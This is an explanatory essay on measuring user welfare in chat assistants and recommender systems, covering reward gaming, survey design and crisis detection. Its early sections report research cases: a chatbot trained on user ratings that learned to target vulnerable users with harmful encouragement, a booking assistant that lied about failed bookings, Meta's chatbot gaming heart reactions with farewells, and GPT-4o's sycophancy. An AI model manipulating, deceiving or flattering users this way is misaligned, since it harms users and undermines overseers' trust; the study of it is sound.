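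Chat assistants have more opportunity for this sort of influence than recommenders, because people tell them so much. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues further trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use, and some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the urge. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage these users' urges.

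The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This resembles the loneliness example, except that the policy was learned rather than stated as a rule. The descriptions of these users mentioned gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when those details were left out.

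Standard tests for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Some of the countermeasures also worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to lie to users by saying that failed bookings had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove such conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

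Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many real people would reward bad advice. Two large companies have since described what happened when they trained on feedback from real users.

### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Meta's AI chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to any reply, and do so for about 0.1% of them. The researchers chose this signal because it was clearly positive, common enough to use and correlated with retention. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%.

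That analysis controlled for some differences between users, such as how much they used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that better replies cause people to return. Users may also return without being better off. A lonely user who comes back every evening raises retention even if the habit harms the rest of their life.

Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. The team then added the prediction to the chatbot's training objective, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

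| | Baseline (no weight on hearts) | Moderate (weight 0.1) | Aggressive (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows the gaming. People often add a heart to end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The aggressive version learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", sometimes turn after turn when a user had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one comparison, where a user mentions being unhappy, the baseline reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher predicted score offers a list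 of resources instead.

The 28% increase amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, while the number of replies containing "bye" rose by about 21,000 per million. Most of these farewells therefore received no heart, but they had so little downside for the system that a small rise in the chance of a heart was enough to make them more common.

Hearts rose, so the predictor did what it was built to do, but the connection between hearts and anything more important was weak. Han and colleagues mention that the predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and mainly captured a positive tone. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a measure of loneliness or dependence would have been most informative, but Han and colleagues report none. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether users were better off, and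 some people might even benefit from a farewell at one in the morning.

Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance. That is fair on helpfulness, but its safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's. They suggest that future training should reward hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness, so that a charming farewell can't make up for failing to answer the question.

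### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

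The company had checked the update in several ways before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No launch-blocking problem reported |
| Tests on a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
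| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the replies felt | Some testers found them slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not part of the launch process. All three measures in the user tests tend to favour a flattering model, so their agreement added little evidence. The tests also counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal used, and a model trained to earn those ratings will usually score well.

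For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that test users were more likely to return daily to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. That warning was the one signal that detected the problem, and OpenAI overruled it because the metrics looked good.

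Complaints began at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on the Monday. That version was also one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it partly for its gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The company later said it would treat personality and similar issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process and promised to give more weight to expert testers. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Long-term satisfaction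 is harder to game with a single compliment, but a user who has come to depend on the assistant might well report high satisfaction.

The new tests had some effect on what OpenAI measured and disclosed. The company listed reduced sycophancy among the main advances of GPT-5. For GPT-5.1, it published results on mental health and emotional reliance, and disclosed that one version did slightly worse on both than its October predecessor.

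Commercial pressure continued to favour the old measures. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, it faced the largest user backlash in its history, according to Platformer, and restored access. The protests are hard to interpret, partly because some of those users had presumably benefited from the older model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

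User ratings reward flattery in chat models, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are its main source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, with three measures of sycophancy, and found that most of it was already present before the models learned from preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were small models trained on fixed datasets, so the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of what live ratings did to GPT-4o, but it suggests that a company could stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down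 data and still have a sycophantic model.

### Remedies and their costs

Designers can protect a welfare signal in several ways, and each sacrifices some of its usefulness.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signal as a held-out measure | Any reward to the system for influencing it | The signal cannot guide the system directly |
| Use several signals | Success by gaming only one | More measurement, and little protection if the signals share a bias |
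| Limit optimisation | Heavy selection for rare, high-scoring behaviour | Smaller gains, and no obvious stopping point |
| Block the system's influence on the measure | Reward for changing the person or the answer | Loss of helpful influence, and reliance on a correct causal model |

**Held-out measures.** A system has no reason to distort a held-out survey, but relying on one delays the correction of harm. If the survey shows overseers that lonely users are getting lonelier, the system still can't use it to work out which of yesterday's messages to avoid. Staff have to guess the cause, change something and wait for the next survey, while the harm continues.

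The protection also weakens as a team repeatedly uses the survey to choose between versions. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that are equally good for people and launches the one with the best survey result. On average, chance alone will make the winner look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. A panel that had no part in the choice would reveal this error, so a company should reserve one for the final check.

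A signal can also take on a new role without anyone deciding that it should. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a platform's campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's responses to the campaign and adjusted their feeds, and the platform became more engaging, even after the campaign ended. A platform that puts a well-being question in its app must keep the answers, and even the taps, out of the recommender's training data.

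**Several signals.** Meta's safety and helpfulness terms probably kept the farewells from becoming more common, but OpenAI's experience shows that a new signal can dilute an old one. Designers usually combine signals in a weighted sum, which allows a large gain on one to offset a loss on another. A minimum standard for each signal prevents this. In the loneliness example, the system would stop pushing lonely users if their welfare had a weight above 0.4, because pushing them scores 2 − 0.4 × 5 = 0 at that weight and less than zero above it. A minimum standard would spare designers from having to find the right weight. Both approaches make the loneliness measure part of the objective, which gives the system an incentive to game it.

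The most useful signal to add is one whose errors differ from those of the existing signals. Flattery raises thumbs ratings, stated preferences and the rate at which users return each day, so a fourth measure of enjoyment would have added less to OpenAI's checks than a small panel of users' friends and relatives.

**Limited optimisation.** Han and colleagues used a low weight on hearts, chose from only four replies at a time and penalised the model for straying from its original version. These limits are easy to apply, and in the example with gushing replies, choosing from four was better than choosing from one or 16. But designers can't tell from the average reward, or any other proxy score, where to stop, so they still need a held-out measure of quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a more selective limit that weakens training where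 the reward is likely to be wrong. This depends on the system recognising where that is, and a reward model trained on people who enjoy flattery may score flattery wrongly with high confidence.

**Blocking influence.** Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks it actually receives. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions. But if designers train the model on people whose tastes the recommender has already altered, its predictions will reflect that earlier influence. The method also removes only the incentive to change opinions, so the system could still change them by accident. If applied to loneliness, the method would also remove any reward for making people less lonely.

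A narrower version lets the system affect people but prevents it from influencing how their welfare is measured. An independent program could choose at random whom to survey and when, and email the question days later without telling the chat system. This stops the system from cheering people up just before they are asked. However, fewer people reply to an email than to a prompt on the screen.

Designers can also withhold the signal that allows targeting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. Without the loneliness signal, the system in the first example wouldn't push anyone, but it also couldn't suggest phoning a friend. Withholding the signal is also hard in a chat assistant, which can hardly avoid learning that someone is lonely when that person says so.

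## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems provide most of the practical evidence on welfare signals, because large platforms have tested ranking changes on millions of people for more than a decade. Much of that evidence is private. Cunningham and colleagues gathered some of it at a day-long workshop for 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. They then looked for public evidence for each claim, often in leaked Facebook documents. Some of their figures come from platforms they do not name, so outsiders cannot check them.

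### How a ranking score combines predictions

A platform typically scores each post or video for each user with a weighted sum:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *p* is a model's estimate of the chance that this user will take a particular action, such as sharing the post, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Real formulas often contain hundreds more terms and adjustments.

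Suppose a platform gives a weight of 1 to watching a video to the end and a weight of 10 to commenting on it. A model makes these predictions for one viewer (the numbers are invented).

| Video | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of commenting | Chance of calling it worth their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The argument scores 0.30 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.80 and the lesson scores 0.55, so the argument ranks first. If the platform adds the predicted survey answer with a weight of 1, the scores become 1.10 and 1.15, and the lesson moves ahead. At weights below about 0.83, the argument would still rank first.

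Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because it improves *retention*, or how often people keep coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Finding the ranking weights that maximise retention is much harder, because each combination needs a large, long experiment, and in ordinary usage data the effect of a post is mixed up with differences between the people who saw it.

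Short experiments can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A typical launch test would probably have favoured the worse feed in both cases. These results support the argument, made in Lawfare by people with long experience of large platforms, that a company that wants its platform to last has to consider more than engagement.

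### What each signal costs and adds

The main candidates differ enormously in how many people supply them.

| Signal | Who supplies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Every active user | Very little per reading |
| Quality score for a post | Paid raters, or a classifier trained on their labels | Labelling, and keeping the classifier up to date |
| Item-level survey | Fewer than one view in 10,000 at Kuaishou | Interruptions, and a model to predict the missing answers |
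| Ranking controls ("see less like this") | A few percent of users at most | Screen space, and defences against people who abuse them |
| User-level survey | A sample of users | Thousands of answers for each comparison |

**Item-level surveys.** Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item-level surveys. Platforms have to predict most of the answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Part of the shortfall may be due to noise in the answers; if half the variation were noise, the correlation with people's underlying opinions would be about 0.28.

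Even a correlation of 0.2 can be useful to a system choosing from many posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, picking the post with the highest prediction out of 100 raises the expected answer by half a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how much individual answers vary). But the bell-curve assumption is least safe for the posts with the highest predictions, as the chat model that learned to gush illustrates. The workshop participants added that the same model can work well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics.

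In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by its predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. This result is encouraging because the question does not mention accuracy, but the test was short and did not show that users were better off.

Survey questions need careful wording. Answers on a five-point scale tend to cluster at 4 and 5, so YouTube once offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also test wordings until one produces the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way to justify demotions that Facebook already favoured, and its agreement with those measures did not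 independently support them.

Few people use ranking controls, and the default setting matters far more than whether a control exists. When Meta let users choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden, so the low opt-in rate does not show that almost nobody wanted the feature.

The few people who use negative controls provide useful information. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, and used its predictions in ranking. This improved "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But some people report or block posts to harm a rival, so platforms may limit how much any one user's reports count.

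**User-level surveys.** Asking users about a specific experience can detect effects that general well-being questions miss. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general measures of well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the changes and a group that had not had them for six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. On a 100-point well-being scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is less than one point.

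### The price of measuring well-being directly

An experiment that compares two groups of equal size needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 15.7 / *d*<sup>2</sup>

people in each group, where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* (its *power*). Because *d* is squared, an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

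| True effect (SD) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 314,000 |
| 0.002 | 3.9 million | 7.8 million |

Asking the same people before and after the change reduces the required sample size. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves it.

Outside researchers have to pay for every participant. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the best-documented attempt in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They ran a competition for better ranking algorithms, then tested three entries and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension reordered, added or removed posts before users saw them. The team had expected to spend about $50,000 per algorithm on recruiting and paying participants, according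 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024). Recruitment actually cost more than $400,000.

Most of that money went on recruiting people rather than paying them to answer. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, so each response to it cost at least $107. At that price, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would cost about $1.3 million, and detecting one of 0.01 would cost about $34 million. The $34 million figure is hypothetical, because the team had already nearly exhausted the supply of US survey participants for several weeks.

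A platform pays much less because it can survey its own users, but doing so still takes up their time and patience. If 2% of people responded, the platform would have to ask nearly 16 million users to get 314,000 answers. A company may also have legal reasons not to want the result.

A platform can test with fewer users if it tests many changes together. Suppose it makes 25 changes in a year and each lowers well-being by 0.002 standard deviations. A test of any one change would need 3.9 million people per group. If the platform instead withholds all 25 from a random group of users and the effects add up, the difference after a year is 0.05 standard deviations, which a test can detect with 6,300 people per group. Platforms already keep comparison groups like this to measure the combined effect of a team's work on engagement. Such a group would not show which of the 25 changes lowered well-being,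 but it could reveal harm that every individual launch test had missed.

### What a null result leaves open

Stray and colleagues measured well-being with five standard statements, including "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". Averaged over the five algorithms, the effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. The smallest effect the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.053 standard deviations, which is larger than ranking changes usually produce. The result is evidence against a large average effect, but a small benefit or a small harm remains plausible.

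Small average effects can matter on a large platform. An average decline of 0.01 standard deviations could mean that one user in 100 fell by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed. On a platform with a billion users, that would be 10 million people. Even Facebook's survey of 100,000 people would probably not have detected a decline that small. If half the respondents were in each group, an effect had to be at least 0.018 standard deviations for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

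Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also had little exposure to the new rankings. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of use a day on the three sites combined. Changing the rankings for so little time was unlikely to have a large effect on someone's life.

An experiment on individuals misses some effects. If a platform rewarded calmer posts for everybody, people might write and share more of them. An experiment with a few thousand participants is too small to cause that change, and if the platform did cause it, the comparison group would see the calmer posts too. Both groups also continue to use social media, so similar outcomes are not evidence about whether they would be better off without it. An experiment that lasts six months cannot rule out harm that takes years to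 appear.

A null result can still be useful if the team decides in advance what size of effect would change its decision. If it would cancel a launch only for a decline of at least 0.1, the interval from −0.04 to +0.03 rules that out with enough confidence, at least for people like those in the study. If a decline of 0.02 would be serious, the result doesn't settle the question, because the interval includes declines of that size.

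The study did find effects on other outcomes. An index of hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes. An index of good and bad experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038. The algorithm that added news had the largest effect on both hostility (−0.044) and experiences (−0.068). A team that measured only hostility would have picked that algorithm without learning that it worsened users' experiences.

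Measuring more outcomes has drawbacks. People will answer only so many questions, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* notes, and each added outcome raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is about 40%. Stray and colleagues registered their ten main outcomes before the experiment, so readers can at least see how many they tested. The finding on experiences is statistically stronger than the finding on hostility.

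### Inferring value from several kinds of behaviour

Users rarely say directly whether they valued a recommendation, so researchers have tried to learn more from their behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimate the probability that it was valuable from everything the user did. They use a statistical model of how value and the user's actions are related instead of hand-picked weights.

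The model needs an *anchor*, one action whose connection with value the designers are willing to assume. Milli and colleagues applied the method to Twitter notifications and used the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. The method also makes three general assumptions:

1. The anchor carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
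2. Using the anchor does not cause any of the other recorded actions.
3. Once someone uses the anchor, the actions that led up to it reveal nothing more about whether they valued the item.

For example, suppose Twitter's algorithm sends a million notifications, and the designers assume that users value half of them. To estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value, the designers look at old notifications that Twitter sent at random, which they assume nobody valued. If people clicked on 2% of the random notifications, they should also click on 2% of the 500,000 unvalued ones, or 10,000.

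Suppose the million notifications actually receive 28,600 clicks. The model then estimates that users did not value 10,000 of those (35%) and valued the other 65%. Suppose also that users pressed "See less often" after 400 of the clicks. By assumption, all 400 came from the 10,000 unvalued clicks, so people use the button 4% of the time when they click on a notification they don't value. The designers can use this rate to assess any other action. If people who clicked and then replied used the button only 0.28% of the time, the estimated share of unvalued notifications among them is 0.28 / 4 = 7%, so there is an estimated 93% chance that a user who replies valued the notification.

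Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications for millions of users. At first they left out the link between clicking a notification, or opening it from the phone's home screen, and using the anchor. The results made little sense, because most actions appeared to lower the probability of value below the 50% they had assumed. They realised that people often open a notification to find out whether they want fewer like it. Adding the link changed the estimates considerably.

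| Action | Estimated probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Unlike a weighted sum, the method can also learn from combinations of actions. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value when the notification had brought the user there (0.91), but not when the user was already in the app (0.64).

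The estimates depend on assumptions that may be wrong. In the example, the model counts every click above the expected 10,000 as valued, so an algorithm that picked tempting but disappointing notifications would appear to provide value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call that step a rough heuristic. The figure for replies depends on a further assumption, that among people who clicked on a notification they didn't value, those who replied were as likely to use "See less often" as those who did not. Someone in an angry argument may well be less likely to press the button, and the model would then count their replies as a sign of value.

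The choice of anchor also limits what "value" can mean. Milli and colleagues rejected the favourite button as an anchor because people use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations, much as users of Meta's chatbot add a heart to say goodbye. "See less often" is clearer, but it shows only which notifications people reject, so it would not reveal that a late-night viewer who wants every notification is losing sleep.

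Milli and colleagues checked that the estimates followed the order they expected, with a reply counting for more than a click. This is weak evidence, because they had revised the model after an earlier version failed the same kind of check. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers but report no such comparison. A small held-out survey would be well suited to this.

### Ranking by what people say they want

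Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to test whether its ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 US users rated the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger (0.47) and left readers both angrier (0.27) and happier (0.12), so a designer who measured only happiness would have judged the algorithm an improvement.

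The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but it became less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility fell mainly towards the reader's own side and stayed about as common towards the other side. As with the incomplete proxy in the four-attribute model, selecting for what was measured reduced diversity. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards political opponents avoided much of this problem. The researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from for each feed, so the results might be better or worse on a real platform with thousands of candidates.

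Two companies have since tested survey-based ranking on live users. *Retentive Relevance*, a study at Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The study collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared this question with two others, which asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests.

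The question about returning was by far the best at predicting return. A model based on behaviour alone was right 78% of the time about whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference. Meta then trained a model to predict the answers. It raised the rank of videos whose predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, lowered those below 0.38, and left the rest alone. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

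At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues gave answers to the satisfaction questionnaire their own small set of parameters in the ranking model, so that the far more numerous clicks and watch times would not outweigh them. In a week-long test in two parts of the app, this change raised the rate of "satisfied" answers by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and lowered the rate of "dissatisfied" answers by 0.7% and 1.1%. Time spent in the app also rose, by 0.40% and 0.34%.

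Li and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of lasting value, but a week is too short to show that. More time could be bad for someone who meant to be asleep. The improvement in satisfaction was also measured with the survey that the system was trained on, the same weakness as in OpenAI's user tests of GPT-4o. The survey question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses the videos people dislike enough to skip at once. Meta's survey could appear after any video, including skipped ones.

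### Surveys, retention and welfare

Cunningham and colleagues consider wider use of item-level surveys and better quality scores among the most promising near-term improvements. The case for surveys is that people's considered answers differ from their clicks in ways that matter, as they did for political tweets. But answers can also differ from clicks because of noise or because of who chose to reply.

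A small difference in willingness to reply can badly distort a survey's results. Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, but 2% of satisfied viewers answer the survey and 4% of dissatisfied ones do. Only a third of respondents will be satisfied. Meta's researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, based on their age, region and past use. This works only if people who answer have the same opinions as similar people who don't.

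Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers about returning improved the prediction of who would come back, which suggests that the survey provides new information. They also cited the answers' very low overlap with clicks, likes and other engagement. Low overlap is weaker evidence on its own, because random answers would show it too.

But that evidence concerns retention, which may be a poor guide to welfare. Retention does have some advantages as a measure. A misleading headline can get people to click but not to keep returning, and in the YouTube and Facebook experiments, low-quality content eventually reduced activity on the platforms. People also decide whether to return with some experience of what they will get. Yet a lonely chatbot user may also return every evening, so asking whether people will return measures loneliness and habit as well as satisfaction. Bakhshi and colleagues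 caution that their results do not establish longer-term value to users.

The "worth your time" question may be useful even though it was found to add nothing to the prediction of next-day visits, because it may measure something that retention misses. For example, a viewer might say that last night's videos were not worth the time and still open the app again tonight. That answer would be a poor predictor of retention, but it could be very useful evidence about the viewer's welfare.

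A platform could investigate this by finding videos for which people's answers to the two questions differ. It could show one random group more of the videos that people expect to return for but do not consider worth their time, and another group more of the videos that people consider worth their time but do not expect to return for. A month later, it could ask both groups about regret and sleep. Effects tend to be larger on specific questions like these than on questions about life in general. If the difference were 0.1 standard deviations, about 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect it.

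## Monitoring chat assistants for rare harm to users

A panel of 1,570 people per group can detect a modest change in how rested or regretful most users feel, but it is almost useless for detecting suicidal crises. If 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week, each group would contain two or three of them. Even if a chat assistant lowered the well-being of that 0.15% by two standard deviations, a trial would need about 1.7 million people per group to detect the change in average well-being. To find harm this rare, a company has to examine the conversations of a very large number of people, almost none of whom are in crisis.

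### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people in crisis and about 9,985 others, so only about 12% of its alarms are right. An alarm still raises the probability that a user is in crisis about eighty-fold, but most alarms are false because there are about 666 users not in crisis for every one who is.

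Catching more of the people in crisis would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught 95% of people in crisis, 12.5% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 57%. The share would be lower for rarer conditions. If only 700 users in a million showed signs of psychosis, about 6% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

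### What should follow an alarm

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. Let *b* be the good that a response does for someone in crisis and *c* the harm it does to someone who is not. Responding is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis is above

*c* / (*b* + *c*).

Most detectors produce a score, and the designers choose how high it must be to trigger an alarm. The table shows three possible settings of one detector, with invented error rates.

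| Setting | People in crisis flagged | Others flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 98%, 3% false alarms) | 1,470 | 29,955 | 4.7% |
| Middle (catches 90%, 1% false alarms) | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Strict (catches 60%, 0.05% false alarms) | 900 | 499 | 64% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 21 false alarms for each extra person found, and moving from middle to loose adds about 166. If the alarm triggers only a gentle message with a helpline number, a company might accept 200 unnecessary messages to reach one more person in crisis, in which case it should choose the loose setting. A human review exposes a private conversation to a stranger. A company that would accept 50 unnecessary reviews to find one more person, but not 166, should choose the middle setting. Calling a relative could reveal a secret or alert an abusive parent. A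 company that would accept at most two mistaken calls for each correct one should choose the strict setting.

Reviewers can also screen alarms before anyone makes a call. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real crises flagged by the middle setting and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. For every million users, the company would then make 1,215 correct calls, compared with 900 under the strict setting alone, and the same number of mistaken calls, 499. But reviewers would have to read 11,335 conversations per million users. If each conversation took five minutes, a service with 900 million weekly users would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers.

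OpenAI combines these responses in a feature that lets adults nominate someone for the company to notify, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). When the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to assess the case within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice that doesn't include any of the chat. A small team can keep to that schedule only if very few alarms reach it, so the threshold must be strict, the feature must cover few people, or both.

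Coverage may well be low. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had not mentioned the feature to the reporter, her editor or a colleague who had just signed up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The feature also did not work in voice conversations. If 5% of users had enrolled (an invented figure), the feature would cover about 75 of the 1,500 people in crisis, and the strict setting would catch 45 of them. The number could be lower, since a psychologist told NPR that people who have never confided in anyone may be reluctant to sign up.

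### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The last column applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
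| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress or how many people experience it over time. The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning over a year would be 0.15% if the same people showed them every week, and about 7.5% if each week's group were unrelated to the last.

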